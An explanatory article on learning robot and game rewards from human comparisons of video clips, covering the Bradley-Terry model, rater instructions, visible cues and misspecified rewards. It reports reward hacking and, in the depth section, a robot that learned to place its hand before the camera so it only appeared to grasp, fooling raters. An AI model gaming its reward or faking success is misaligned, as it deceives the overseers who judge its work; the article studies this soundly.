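# When human raters judge by what they can see: visible cues and misspecified rewards in robotics and games

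## How a reward is learned from people comparing video clips

Many robots and game-playing programs learn their task from people who watch pairs of short videos and say which is better. Someone comparing two videos of a walking robot may well pick the one where the robot looks faster, even though the designers also wanted it to avoid wearing out its motors and to still be standing after an hour. Training on such answers can produce a robot that is fast but has few of the other qualities the designers wanted.

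### Rewards and policies

These systems use reinforcement learning, which means learning by trial and error from a numerical score. An agent (the program that controls the robot or plays the game) observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. The situation then changes and the cycle repeats. The agent chooses actions using its policy, usually a neural network that takes in an observation and outputs a probability for each possible action. The reward function assigns a reward to each situation and action. Training gradually adjusts the policy to make the total reward as large as possible. For a simulated walking robot, the observation could be the angles and speeds of the joints, the action a set of torques (twisting forces) at those joints, and the reward the distance covered since the last time step.

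This procedure does not check whether the reward function is a good one. Somebody has to write that function, and Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that in many applications success is hard to define formally and hard to measure. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. A reward for either task would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is not clear which function. Most people can still recognise a clean table, so they can judge a robot's attempt even when it has too many joints, or a body too unlike their own, for them to demonstrate the task.

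Having a person score every step would take far too much time, because these agents need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Christiano and colleagues instead had people judge less than 1% of the agent's interactions with the environment. They fitted a function to those judgments and used it to compute the rewards for everything else.

Kaufmann and colleagues trace this kind of learning from preferences to two groups who introduced it independently in 2011. The closest forerunners of Christiano and colleagues' 2017 work dealt with small problems, such as systems with four degrees of freedom, and relied on hand-picked features. Christiano and colleagues moved to simulated bodies with dozens of degrees of freedom and to Atari video games played from the screen image. They also asked raters to compare short excerpts instead of whole runs, which let them collect roughly a hundred times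 as many comparisons with less than ten times as much human time.

### The training loop

The method uses two neural networks, a policy and a reward model that estimates the reward for a given observation and action. A rater compares short recordings of behaviour, called clips (papers often say "trajectory segments"). Three processes run at the same time and pass their results to one another.

The policy acts in the environment and produces long recordings of behaviour. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy to increase the total reward that the reward model predicts. The problem is then like any other in reinforcement learning, except that the reward function keeps changing while the agent trains.

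Meanwhile, the system cuts clips from the recordings and sends them to a rater in pairs. The rater picks the better clip, marks the two as equally good, or says they cannot be compared, in which case the system discards the pair. To choose which pairs to send, Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models, usually three, on different random resamples of the answers. They drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed and kept those on which the models disagreed most. They called this a crude approximation, and on some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random.

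The remaining process fits the reward model to the answers collected so far, and the refitted model then supplies the policy's reward. As the policy improves, it produces behaviour that no rater has yet seen, so raters must keep comparing new clips. For the simulated robots, a quarter of all comparisons came from an untrained policy at the start, and the rate of new questions then fell as training went on. When the researchers instead collected every label at the beginning, the reward model captured only part of the true reward, and agents that maximised this partial reward sometimes behaved bizarrely.

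### From answers to a reward

Fitting a reward model to comparisons requires a link between rewards, which are numbers, and preference labels, which only record which clip won. Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating scores from pairwise contests. Write $R_1$ for the total reward that the reward model assigns to clip 1, summed over all its time steps, and $R_2$ for the total of clip 2. The predicted probability that a rater prefers clip 1 is then

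$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_1 - R_2)}}$$

Only the difference between the totals matters. If the totals are equal, the probability is 0.5. If clip 1 is ahead by 1, the probability is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 0.73. A lead of 2 gives 0.88 and a lead of 5 gives more than 0.99. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' Elo ratings gives an estimate of how likely one is to beat the other.

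The reward model starts with arbitrary predictions, and training adjusts it to make the raters' actual answers as probable as possible. The quantity it minimises is the cross-entropy loss,

$$L = -\sum \left[\, \mu_1 \log P(1 \succ 2) + \mu_2 \log P(2 \succ 1) \,\right]$$

where the sum runs over all the comparisons. The pair $(\mu_1, \mu_2)$ is the preference label: (1, 0) if the rater chose clip 1, (0, 1) if the rater chose clip 2, and (0.5, 0.5) for a tie. Take again the pair in which clip 1 leads by 1. If the rater did choose clip 1, this comparison adds $-\log 0.73$, about 0.31, to the loss. If the rater chose clip 2, it adds about 1.31, and the fit comes under much stronger pressure to raise the reward of whatever is in clip 2 or to lower that of clip 1.

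Because the formula uses only differences, adding the same constant to the reward of every step changes nothing when the clips are equally long. The learned reward therefore has no natural zero, and Christiano and colleagues rescaled it to a mean of zero and a fixed spread before passing it to the policy. A single label also contains little information, because the rater's one answer covers every time step in a clip, and clips of simulated robots lasted between 15 and 60 steps, depending on the task. The fitting process determines how much credit to assign to each step, and to which of its features.

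### What the formula assumes about the rater

Two assumptions in this set-up matter for everything that follows.

One assumption is that a rater's preference between two clips depends only on the sum of the reward over each clip. The order of events within a clip doesn't matter, nor does anything that happens after it ends. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, call this sum the "partial return" and think the assumption is flawed. They describe two clips of a car moving at high speed near a brick wall. In one, the car is heading straight for the wall but has not hit it when the clip stops. In the other, the car escapes an imminent crash with only a scrape. The scrape lowers the sum for the second clip, but the first clip ends before the crash can lower its sum, so the first clip scores higher. Knox and colleagues suspect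 that most people would prefer the second.

Knox and colleagues instead propose regret, which measures how far the actions in a clip fall short of the best ones available. For tasks without chance events, this amounts to also counting how good or bad the situation is at the clip's start and end. When they collected preferences from people in a simple grid world, regret predicted the answers better than the sum did, and the rewards learned with it led to policies that matched people's interests better. However, a grid world is very different from a robot arm, and the regret model assumes that raters can tell good decisions from bad ones. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this will be less true where raters lack expertise. The sum is still used in practice. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) accepts that regret fits human preferences better, but describes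 the sum as appealing because learning a reward with it is simpler and much research already builds on it.

The other assumption is that raters' errors are random. The Bradley-Terry formula already allows for some error, since it lets a rater choose the worse clip now and then, most often when the two are close. Christiano and colleagues added a further allowance, because people also slip when the answer is obvious. They assumed that in 10% of cases the rater answers uniformly at random, which changes the predicted probability to

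$$P' = 0.9\,P + 0.05$$

For a lead of 1, the probability drops slightly, from 0.73 to 0.71. For a very large lead, it levels off at 0.95, so a single surprising answer can no longer dominate the fit.

The correction cannot account for errors that consistently favour one kind of behaviour. Suppose a rater always picks the faster-looking robot, even when the slower one did the job better. Those errors do not cancel out over many comparisons. The model has no term for a rater's bias, so the simplest way for it to fit the answers is to assign higher reward to speed.

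### The conditions under which people rated

The experiments covered eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. Clips lasted 1.5 seconds for the robots and about 1.7 seconds for the games, and raters took 3 to 5 seconds per answer on average. Each robot task used 700 human comparisons and each Atari game used 5,500, so each experiment took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. Most raters were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm and had only brief written guidance on each task, though one of the researchers rated the clips for two of the robots.

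The researchers deliberately kept the clips short. When clips were very short, raters spent most of their time working out what was going on. Beyond a certain length, the time per answer grew in proportion to the length of the clip, and the researchers chose the shortest length at which this happened. Single frames were quicker to look at but much less informative, and would have required many more comparisons to achieve the same results.

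The standard reward functions for the robot tasks penalise large torques. Christiano and colleagues removed this penalty because a person watching can't directly see torques, so they thought the original rewards represented human preferences poorly. This was sensible in an experiment testing whether the method could recover a reward from comparisons. But the designers of a physical robot would presumably still care about large torques, which may cause heat, wear and broken gears.

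The researchers hid each task's own reward function (the true reward) from the agent and used it only to score performance. They also ran versions in which a program answered the comparisons by looking up the true reward. With 700 labels, agents performed nearly as well as those trained directly on the true reward in all the simulated robot tasks, but results on the Atari games were more mixed. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient, depending on the robot task. Each result with human raters comes from a single run, so a small difference between human and program labels is weak evidence that one is better.

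The method also worked where no true reward existed. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a plain-language account of the same project, describes a simulated one-legged robot that learned to do backflips from about 900 answers. The rater spent less than an hour giving them, while the robot gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function for the backflip by hand, but it produced a less elegant flip.

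### Preference-based training of robots in 2026

The 2017 work scaled the method up to deep neural networks, and current systems keep its central question but change much else. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, survey 114 methods for judging robot behaviour and find that the Bradley-Terry model is still common among those that learn a score from comparisons. The answers can now come from vision-language models (networks that process images together with text), a written reward function or the order of events in a recording, as well as from people. Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Checker*, see the same shift towards learned and simulated judges, but consider human verdicts, though costly, still the labels closest to the intended task.

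Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) note in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* that most research on preference learning in robotics uses a written reward function to answer the comparisons, and involves people only in a few qualitative demonstrations. Cost explains much of this practice. A program that answers from the true reward cannot be misled by appearances, so good results from such experiments provide little evidence about what happens when a person judges by eye.

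AI raters also work from video. *TrustRoboReward* (2026) includes a prompt that gives a model two recordings of a robot attempting the same task and asks it to answer A, B or tie. In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) use no new human labels. They train a general-purpose reward model on more than a million recordings and construct the comparisons themselves, for instance by pairing an expert demonstration with a failed attempt, or a normal recording with one that runs partly backwards.

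In some work on physical robots, people still do the rating, usually in small numbers of comparisons. In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a robot arm learned to lift a banana from 5 human labels and to open a drawer from 10, supplemented by thousands of unlabelled pairs. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected between 239 and 325 pairs for each task, such as folding shorts or putting toast on a plate. Their raters watched two complete attempts side by side and compared them on several named qualities, including speed, smoothness and damage. The researchers fitted the reward model, a vision-language model that takes the camera images as input, with the same Bradley-Terry loss, applied to each quality separately.

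The last step of the loop has changed more. Torne and colleagues consider the trial-and-error algorithms typical of simulation too wasteful for a physical robot, which cannot practise for 70 hours in the background. Their policy instead learns to imitate recorded attempts, each labelled with its scores from the reward model. At run time, the operator asks for behaviour with high scores.

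## Visible cue, proxy and intended goal

A rater comparing two clips of a robot can judge only by the video. Whether this produces a bad reward depends on how the visible features relate to what the designers want.

The intended goal is what the designers want the agent to do, whether or not anyone can write it down. A visible cue is a feature that a rater can see at a glance in a clip, such as distance, speed or posture. A proxy is a quantity that someone judges or rewards in place of the intended goal because it is easier to observe. A cue becomes a proxy when raters use it instead of the goal to choose between clips. Some proxies are not visible on video, because a programmer who writes a reward function by hand can use any quantity in the simulator.

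The true reward in an experiment can be a poor proxy for the intended goal. *Preference Transformer* (2023), a paper on a type of reward model, describes two clips of Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, in a maze. A program that judged by the true reward selected the clip in which Ant was closer to its destination. The human rater chose the other clip because Ant had flipped over in the one the program selected. A rater who disagrees with the true reward can therefore be right about the goal.

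Reward misspecification is a mismatch between the reward an agent is trained on and the intended goal. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, call a reward misspecified if it fails to preserve the ranking that the real objective would give. One reversed pair in that ranking is enough, so almost every learned reward is misspecified to some degree. In practice, the damage depends on whether training pushes the agent towards behaviour that the reward overrates.

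### Four relations between cue and goal

Sometimes the visible cue is the intended goal. Christiano and colleagues told raters that Cheetah, a simulated runner with a front and a back leg, should move to the right as fast as possible. If the designers want only speed, a rater who judges by speed can be wrong only by misjudging which clip is faster.

A cue can also be a reliable sign of something else. A 1.5-second clip can't show whether a hopping robot will still be upright a minute later. But a robot whose body is high and steady usually has a better chance than one that is already tipping over, so it makes sense to look at posture.

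Other cues are good signs only within a certain range. Suppose the designers of a walking robot care about its speed $v$, in metres per second, and about wear, which grows with the square of the speed. The value of its behaviour to them might be

$$G(v) = v - 0.1\,v^2$$

The robot's value rises with speed up to 5 m/s. Beyond that, the added wear outweighs the extra speed, and at 10 m/s the value is zero, below the 1.6 of a robot walking at 2 m/s. A rater who sees early clips at 1 and 3 m/s is right to pick the faster one. Once training has produced clips at 6 and 9 m/s, picking the faster one is a mistake, because its value is 0.9 and the slower one's is 2.4, but the rater cannot see wear in the video.

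*Correlated Proxies* (2024) builds a formal definition around this pattern. It starts from a base policy $\pi_{\text{base}}$, meaning some ordinary way of behaving, and requires the proxy reward to correlate positively with the true reward $R$ over the situations and actions that this policy produces. Reward hacking then occurs when a policy $\pi$ optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy:

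$$J(\pi, R) < J(\pi_{\text{base}}, R)$$

Here $J$ is a policy's expected true reward. If the base policy in the example walks at 1 to 3 m/s, speed correlates almost perfectly with value, but a policy that has learned to run at 10 m/s is still reward hacking. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) keeps this definition, which implies that a good correlation on early clips is weak evidence about what will happen after training.

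When people rate text, the corresponding cue is answer length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that raters disproportionately choose longer answers, and that training on their preferences can turn a slight skew in the labels into a much larger one in the model. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found a consistent but modest length effect in the preference data it examined.

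Finally, the cue can conflict with the goal in the clips that raters compare. The Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah* documentation gives the standard reward for Cheetah as forward speed minus 0.1 times the sum of the squared torques at its six joints. Each torque setting lies between −1 and 1, so the penalty is at most 0.6 per step. Suppose one clip shows Cheetah running at 5.0 m/s with every joint at full torque, and another shows it at 4.6 m/s with squared torques that sum to 1. The slower robot earns slightly more reward, 4.5 per step against 4.4, but a rater who notices any difference will probably pick the faster one. Speed, the visible cue, is therefore the same as the goal only if the designers don't care about torque.

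Raters can also mark down good behaviour because it looks bad. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips with the total true reward displayed above each, as a reference for ambiguous pairs. In some comparisons, most of them still preferred the clip with the lower total because the higher-scoring one looked clumsy or indirect. With so few volunteers, this illustrates the problem but doesn't reliably measure it. If the designers only want the task done, clumsiness is a misleading cue, but if they want a robot that people are comfortable working beside, the written reward is incomplete.

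### What the contractors were told to look for

Christiano and colleagues told their contractors which cues to judge by. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, and Walker, a two-legged one, the first priority was movement of the robot's centre to the right. If two clips were roughly tied, the one with the higher centre won. Swimmer and Cheetah had to move right as fast as possible. For Ant, standing upright came first and speed to the right was the tiebreaker, an order that apparently helped the training.

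The designers, rather than the contractors, replaced a hard question with an easier one when they wrote the cues into the task. Contractors who followed these rules were applying cues that someone familiar with the robots had picked for them, so the experiments provide little evidence on whether people left to themselves overvalue speed.

Because of the order of the cues in the Hopper rule, a robot that lunges to the right and is about to topple beats one that hops more slowly and steadily, as long as the fall comes after the clip ends. Raters could not correct for this, because the instructions told them to judge only what they saw in the clip. In the Atari games, they were also told to ignore how the agent had got into its situation, for instance whether it had more lives left. These rules suit the Bradley-Terry formula, which counts only the reward collected inside the clip. But in Knox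 and colleagues' example of the two cars, a rater who followed the rules would have to favour the car speeding towards the wall over the one that escaped with a scrape.

Whether a visible cue indicates good behavior depends on the task. In the normal version of the racing game Enduro, raters rewarded the agent for passing as many cars as it could. In a second version, the goal was to stay level with the other cars, so passing them counted against the agent.

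### What removing the torque penalty concedes

Christiano and colleagues said they removed the torque penalties because raters can't see torque. This reasoning conflates what people want from a robot with what they can judge from a video of it. An engineer who saw the torque readings next to each clip would presumably often prefer the gentler movement.

The removal did let the researchers test the algorithm without also testing whether people can see everything in a reward. Some of their other changes made the test harder. They stopped runs from ending when a robot fell over, because the ending gives away information about the task, and they blacked out the score in the Atari images so that the networks could not get the reward from the screen.

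Still, the researchers changed the benchmark to fit what raters can see, so their finding that human labels work nearly as well as the true reward applies to goals without the part that raters could not see. If they had kept the torque penalty, the program's labels would have reflected it and the human labels would not. Comparing the resulting agents would then have given some indication of how much worse an agent does when raters cannot see part of the goal.

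That penalty probably matters more in some tasks than in others. For a fast Cheetah, the maximum of 0.6 per step is a small part of the reward. It can matter more in Reacher, where a two-jointed arm has to bring its fingertip to a target. The Farama Foundation's *Reacher* documentation defines the reward as minus the distance to the target in metres, minus 0.1 times the sum of the squared torques. Full torque at both joints therefore lowers the reward by 0.2 per step, as much as being 20 centimetres off target. According to the Farama Foundation, the standard Ant reward also subtracts a penalty for contact forces, which are equally hard to see in a clip.

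### Later instructions

Some later researchers added energy use back to the stated goal without giving raters a way to judge it. In *Preference Transformer*, the raters were the researchers themselves, watching three-second clips. Their instructions for Hopper and Walker were to prefer movement as far to the right as possible "while minimizing energy costs", but the working rules covered only gait and distance. A robot that landed unsteadily or walked on one leg lost the comparison even if it had travelled further, and raters used distance to decide near-ties. *Uni-RLHF* (2024), a platform for collecting human feedback, gave crowd workers almost the same text. Both sets of instructions reverse the 2017 order of criteria for these robots and treat distance as a good sign only while the gait is normal.

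Raters could not see energy use, but this did little visible harm to the scores. On a scale where a random policy gets 0 and an expert 100, the *Preference Transformer* policies trained on human labels averaged 83.7 on the hopping and walking tasks, against 84.4 for policies trained on the written reward, which penalizes energy use. However, the score combines speed, energy use and staying upright, so it can hide a rise in energy use. The policies also learned from fixed recordings, which probably limited how far they could drift into strained movements.

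In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) had people rate single clips on a scale of their own choosing instead of comparing pairs. For Reacher, the best clips were those in which the fingertip stayed near the target throughout, followed by those in which it reached the target several times, then those in which it reached the target once and left. The worst were those in which the arm never approached the target or moved too fast. The guidance described slower, controlled movements as better than fast, unstable ones. This visible difference may partly make up for the missing torque penalty.

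Speed is only a rough sign of torque, though. Torque changes an arm's speed, so an arm already spinning can keep going with little torque, while a short, jerky movement may need a lot. The guidance may just be meant to encourage controlled movement, in which case speed is part of the goal and not a proxy for torque.

The 2017 and 2026 instructions can also lead raters to prefer different Reacher clips. Suppose one arm hovers 10 centimetres from the target throughout, while another spends half the clip on the target and half 20 centimetres away. Ignoring torque, the written reward gives both the same total. Christiano and colleagues told raters that being near for a while and far for a while was worse than staying at an intermediate distance, so their raters should prefer the hovering arm. Raters following the guidance from Kharyal and colleagues would probably prefer the other arm, because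 the hovering one never reaches the target. Even for a task this simple, designers have to decide what "close to the goal" means, and the reward model will learn whichever version they give raters.

### Similar failures with different causes

Several other failures also produce an agent that scores well but behaves badly. Wang and colleagues list some of them as synonyms or close relatives of reward hacking, but they need different remedies.

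A hand-written proxy involves no rater. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that the agent often optimises the objective exactly as specified. The fault then lies in the specification. Christiano and colleagues allowed for random label error by assuming that 10% of answers are arbitrary.

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) use the term "reward misidentification" for cases where a learned reward predicts held-out labels well but produces bad behaviour when optimised. This can happen even when every label is correct, and in one of their tasks, using more labels did not solve it.

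In goal misgeneralisation, the policy learns the wrong goal even though the reward is correct during training. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always on the right, so agents could confuse running to the right with getting the coin.

An agent can also make the rater believe something false, as when a robot hand that OpenAI described only appeared to grasp an object. By contrast, a rater who judges by a visible cue may see the clip accurately. For example, the robot may really be faster, even though speed is not what the designers wanted.

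| Failure | What goes wrong | Who or what makes the mistake | Would more labels correct it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging by a visible cue | Labels consistently favour a feature that departs from the goal | The rater, or the designer who wrote the cue into the instructions | No, if raters see the same video and follow the same instructions |
| Hand-written proxy | The written reward leaves out or misweights part of the goal | The designer | No, the designer has to rewrite the reward |
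| Random label error | The rater sometimes picks the worse clip by accident | The rater | Mostly, because the slips tend to average out |
| Reward misidentification | The reward model explains the labels by the wrong features | The reward model | Not reliably, though labels on new kinds of behaviour may help |
| Goal misgeneralisation | The agent learns a goal that only matched the correct reward in training | The policy | No, the agent needs more varied training situations |
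| Agent that fools the rater | The behaviour looks like success but is not | The rater, misled by the agent's behaviour | Not from the same view, but a better view may help |

The boundaries between these failures are not always sharp. The walking robot that wears out above 5 m/s is an example. If raters compared only slow clips, all their labels were correct, and a reward model that still rewards speed at 10 m/s is misidentified. If raters also compared fast clips and kept choosing the faster robot, those labels were wrong. The learned reward could be identical in both cases, but comparisons of faster clips might fix the problem in the first case and would reinforce it in the second.

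## Why raters judge robots by what they can see

A rater may favour the faster robot because the video shows little besides speed, the camera angle hides something, the clip ends too soon, or speed is easier to judge than the quality of the work. The remedy depends on the cause. A second camera can reveal a hidden object, but it won't help a rater who already has the relevant information and ignores it.

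### Quantities missing from the picture

Force, torque and energy use are hard to see in a video. A viewer can guess at them from a jerky movement or a heavy landing, but often there is no visible cue. A gripper holding a steel cup looks the same whether it squeezes gently or hard enough to strain its motor. Christiano and colleagues removed the torque penalties from their robot tasks for this reason.

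*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) models a rater who receives an observation $o$ with probability $P(o \mid s)$ when the world is in state $s$. If two states always produce the same observation, even a careful rater cannot tell them apart. The paper proves that ordinary training on preferences then favours policies that score highest on $J_{\text{obs}}$, a measure of how good the behaviour looks to the rater. The gentle grip and the hard one look equally good, so the labels don't train the robot to grip gently.

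Videos can also leave out other information that raters need. In *ICPL*, Yu, Tan and colleagues (2025) asked volunteers to choose between videos of simulated robots. They left out a task in which a robot dog had to follow random commands, because viewers would have found it hard to judge from the video alone whether the dog had obeyed. In two other tasks, a robot hand had to turn an object to a target orientation. Volunteers struggled to estimate how far the object was from the target at any moment, but they could see how often the target changed. This was a good cue because a new target appeared only when the hand reached the old one.

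### One camera and no depth

An object of width $w$ at distance $z$ from a camera has an image width proportional to $w/z$. A claw 10 centimetres wide and half a metre away therefore looks as wide as a 20-centimetre box at one metre. If the claw is also in line with the box, a viewer with no other clue to depth may think the two are touching.

In 2017, OpenAI described a robot that was supposed to learn to grasp objects, with people judging its attempts from video. It instead learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. *AI Finds A Way* attributes the failure to the raters' single view of the scene, and notes that the robot never acquired the fine motor skills needed to handle objects.

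A policy can learn to block the raters' view without any intention to deceive, though OpenAI described it as tricking the evaluators. Blocking the view takes only a rough movement of the arm, which is easier than the precise control needed to close a claw around an object. If raters judge the two equally good, the policy will probably find the easier one first through trial and error, and training will reinforce it.

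The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that raters could easily estimate depth. They left the question and the raters unchanged, which suggests that the raters knew what a grasp was but couldn't see whether the robot had achieved one. OpenAI didn't report how many raters the robot had fooled or how often it grasped objects afterwards, so the case shows that raters can be fooled this way but not how common it is. The lines also can't show how hard a gripper squeezes.

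### Clips that end too soon

Christiano and colleagues kept their clips short to make good use of raters' time. This may have hurt the agent's learning in Qbert, an Atari game in which a character hops around a pyramid of cubes. The agent never learned to finish the first level with human labels. When the labels came from a program that looked up the true reward, it learned slowly but eventually came close to an agent trained directly on that reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that short clips of Qbert are confusing and difficult to evaluate. That could explain why the agent did worse with human labels, but the human result comes from a single run, and the researchers also mention inconsistent contractors and uneven labelling as possible problems across the Atari games.

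Raters often found longer Atari clips easier to compare because the extra footage gave them more context. But a longer clip only helps raters judge consequences that occur before it ends. A few extra seconds may show a robot falling over, but no practical clip is long enough to show a gearbox wearing out.

### An easier question in place of a hard one

Raters can also misjudge a clip that contains everything they need. The psychologists Kahneman and Frederick (2012) describe a common way this happens, which they call "attribute substitution", in *Representativeness Revisited*, a chapter first published in 2002. A person who has to judge one quality instead judges a related one that comes to mind more easily, usually without noticing. For example, someone estimating what proportion of long-distance relationships end within a year may answer according to how easily they can think of couples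 who broke up.

Kahneman and Amos Tversky tested this idea in 1973 with a description of a fictitious graduate student, Tom W., who was orderly, unsociable and fond of corny puns. One group ranked nine fields of study by how closely Tom resembled a typical student in each. Another group ranked the same fields by how likely he was to be studying them. The two rankings should have differed widely, because the description best fitted the less popular fields and the second group had information that cast doubt on it. Instead, the rankings were nearly identical, with a correlation of 0.97, apparently because the second group had judged likelihood by resemblance.

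Expertise does not reliably prevent such mistakes. Kahneman and Frederick recall a survey of 84 people at meetings of mathematical psychologists in 1969, some of whom had written statistics textbooks. When answering intuitively, the respondents put too much trust in small samples, although most of them could have found the correct answers with a quick calculation.

This could also happen when people rate robots. A rater deciding which of two robots walks better has to weigh speed against stability, effort and whatever else the designers care about, but can see at a glance which is faster. Christiano and colleagues' raters took 3 to 5 seconds per answer on average. Their experiments can't confirm the explanation, because the instructions told raters which cues to judge by. A proper test would resemble the one with Tom W. One group would say which robot in each pair is faster, another would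 say which does the job better, and in many pairs the correct answers would differ.

### How volunteers estimated speed

Yu and colleagues documented a related substitution, in which speed itself was the hard thing to judge. Their method, In-Context Preference Learning, uses a large language model to write reward functions as short programs, rather than fitting a reward model to labels. The language model reads a task description and part of the simulator's code, then writes six programs. The system trains a separate policy on each one and makes a video of the result. A person picks the best and the worst video, and the language model uses these choices to write six new programs. After five rounds, the person chooses the best of the five winners. Yu and colleagues count this as 49 comparisons, spread over two to three days because every round requires new training.

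The seven volunteers were aged 19 to 30 and had no experience with the tasks. Five worked on standard simulated robots and two on a jumping task. The task for Ant and for Humanoid, which has a human-like body, was to make the robot run as fast as possible. The volunteers had no speed readings, so they estimated speed by comparing how long the robots took to cover the same distance. They also looked at posture.

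In one Humanoid run, the first six policies had true scores of 0.593, 2.744, 4.520, 0.192, 2.517 and 5.937, which the volunteer could not see. The volunteer first rejected the two lowest-scoring policies, whose robots mostly spun around. The volunteer then ranked the other four by how soon each robot left the field of view, which correctly identified two as slower. Of the remaining two, the volunteer chose the policy that scored 4.520 over the one that scored 5.937. Yu and colleagues attribute this error to small differences in the robots' running directions.

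Some geometry shows how direction can mislead. A robot that runs at speed $v$, at an angle $\theta$ to the shortest line out of the picture, needs a time of

$$t = \frac{d}{v \cos\theta}$$

to cover the distance $d$ to the edge. At the same speed, a robot running diagonally stays in view longer than one running straight across. If the scores are proportional to speed, the better robot would have to run about 40 degrees off the shortest line to leave no sooner than the other. That is more than a small difference, so something else probably contributed. The score is an average over many simulated copies of the robot, taken at the best point sampled in training, while the volunteer watched a video of the final policy. The robot in that video may have been slower than its score suggests.

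The volunteer made another wrong choice in the fourth round, picking a policy that scored 6.363 over one that scored 6.813. Even so, the chosen policies' scores rose overall across the five rounds: 4.521, 6.069, 6.814, 6.363 and 6.983. How quickly a robot left the frame was a poor guide to which of two fast robots was faster, but it was enough to tell a running robot from one spinning on the spot. The method needs little more than that, since the person only has to steer the language model towards better programs.

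We can't tell from these results what the volunteer thought about posture. The first reward program the volunteer selected included a bonus for staying upright, along with terms for forward speed, force, joint angles and the size of the robot's actions, but the language model wrote that program before the volunteer had seen any videos. In later rounds, the model kept the same five terms and adjusted their settings.

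The force term also contains a mistake that nobody could have spotted by watching the videos. Yu and colleagues describe the term as a penalty on excessive force, but the code they print has the opposite effect. It calculates $e^{-F/T}$, where $F$ is the total force and $T$ a constant, and subtracts a small multiple of the result from the reward. This quantity shrinks as force increases, so a robot that uses more force is penalized slightly less. The difference is at most 0.02 per step, which is tiny beside the reward for speed, but the mistake remained in the chosen programs through all five rounds.

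Across the repeated experiments, the best Humanoid score was 8.392 when volunteers chose, 9.227 when a program chose by the true score, and 8.306 when the language model wrote all its reward functions without feedback. The volunteers added very little for this robot. They helped much more with Ant, which had the same instruction. Its best scores were 11.142 with volunteers, 12.040 with the program, and 9.350 without feedback. Each figure is the best of several experiments with few participants, so the Humanoid result is only weak evidence that people find that robot harder to judge.

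In the jumping task, judging by eye worked better than a reward based on height would have. The goal was to make Humanoid jump like a real human. Many policies got off the ground by lifting one leg and pushing off with the other, which would have satisfied a height reward. In the first round, the volunteer passed over such a jump and chose a robot that seemed to be trying to jump with both legs but never left the ground. Later robots bent both legs and lowered their upper bodies before take-off. Of 20 other people, 17 preferred the final result to one produced without feedback. The video showed the raters nearly everything they needed because the goal depended on how the movement looked.

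### Rewards collected or decisions made

So far, the rater has made some kind of mistake about the clip. But researchers also disagree about what a correct label means. The standard formula treats it as a sign of partial return (the reward collected in the clip), and Knox and colleagues treat it as a sign of regret (how far the decisions fell short of the best ones). In a task without chance events, the regret of a clip is

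$$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \left[\, R + V^*(\text{end}) \,\right]$$

where $R$ is the reward collected in the clip and $V^*$ is the most reward that an agent could still collect from a given situation. A clip of perfect decisions has a regret of zero.

The two views can favour different clips. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* uses a driving game in which a vehicle loses 1 point for every move, gains 1 for picking up a coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination, which ends the game. Suppose the vehicle starts five moves from the destination. In clip A, it makes three moves in the wrong direction and picks up the only coin. In clip B, it makes three moves towards the destination.

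| | Clip A: fetches the coin | Clip B: heads for the destination |
|---|---|---|
| Reward collected in the clip | −3 + 1 = −2 | −3 |
| Best possible total from the start | 50 − 5 = 45 | 50 − 5 = 45 |
| Best possible total from the end | 50 − 8 = 42 | 50 − 2 = 48 |
| Regret | 45 − (−2 + 42) = 5 | 45 − (−3 + 48) = 0 |

Clip A has the higher partial return, so the standard formula predicts a 0.73 probability that a rater will prefer it. Using regret instead of partial return in the same formula gives clip B a probability above 0.99. Most people would presumably choose B, because the vehicle has almost arrived.

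To find out which view describes people better, Knox and colleagues recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. They taught them a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid, with rewards in dollars, then had each person compare 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants. The average cross-entropy loss was 0.69 for random guessing, 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret. These losses mean that the typical probability each method assigned to a participant's actual answer was 0.50, 0.54 and 0.57. Regret did better than partial return, but both left most of the variation in people's answers unexplained.

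With between 18 and about 90 labels, regret led to near-optimal policies more often than partial return did. With about 180 or more, both methods always led to near-optimal policies. Partial return's results also depended on a second batch of comparisons, which Knox and colleagues had collected solely to improve them. Without that batch, partial return led to policies worse than acting at random.

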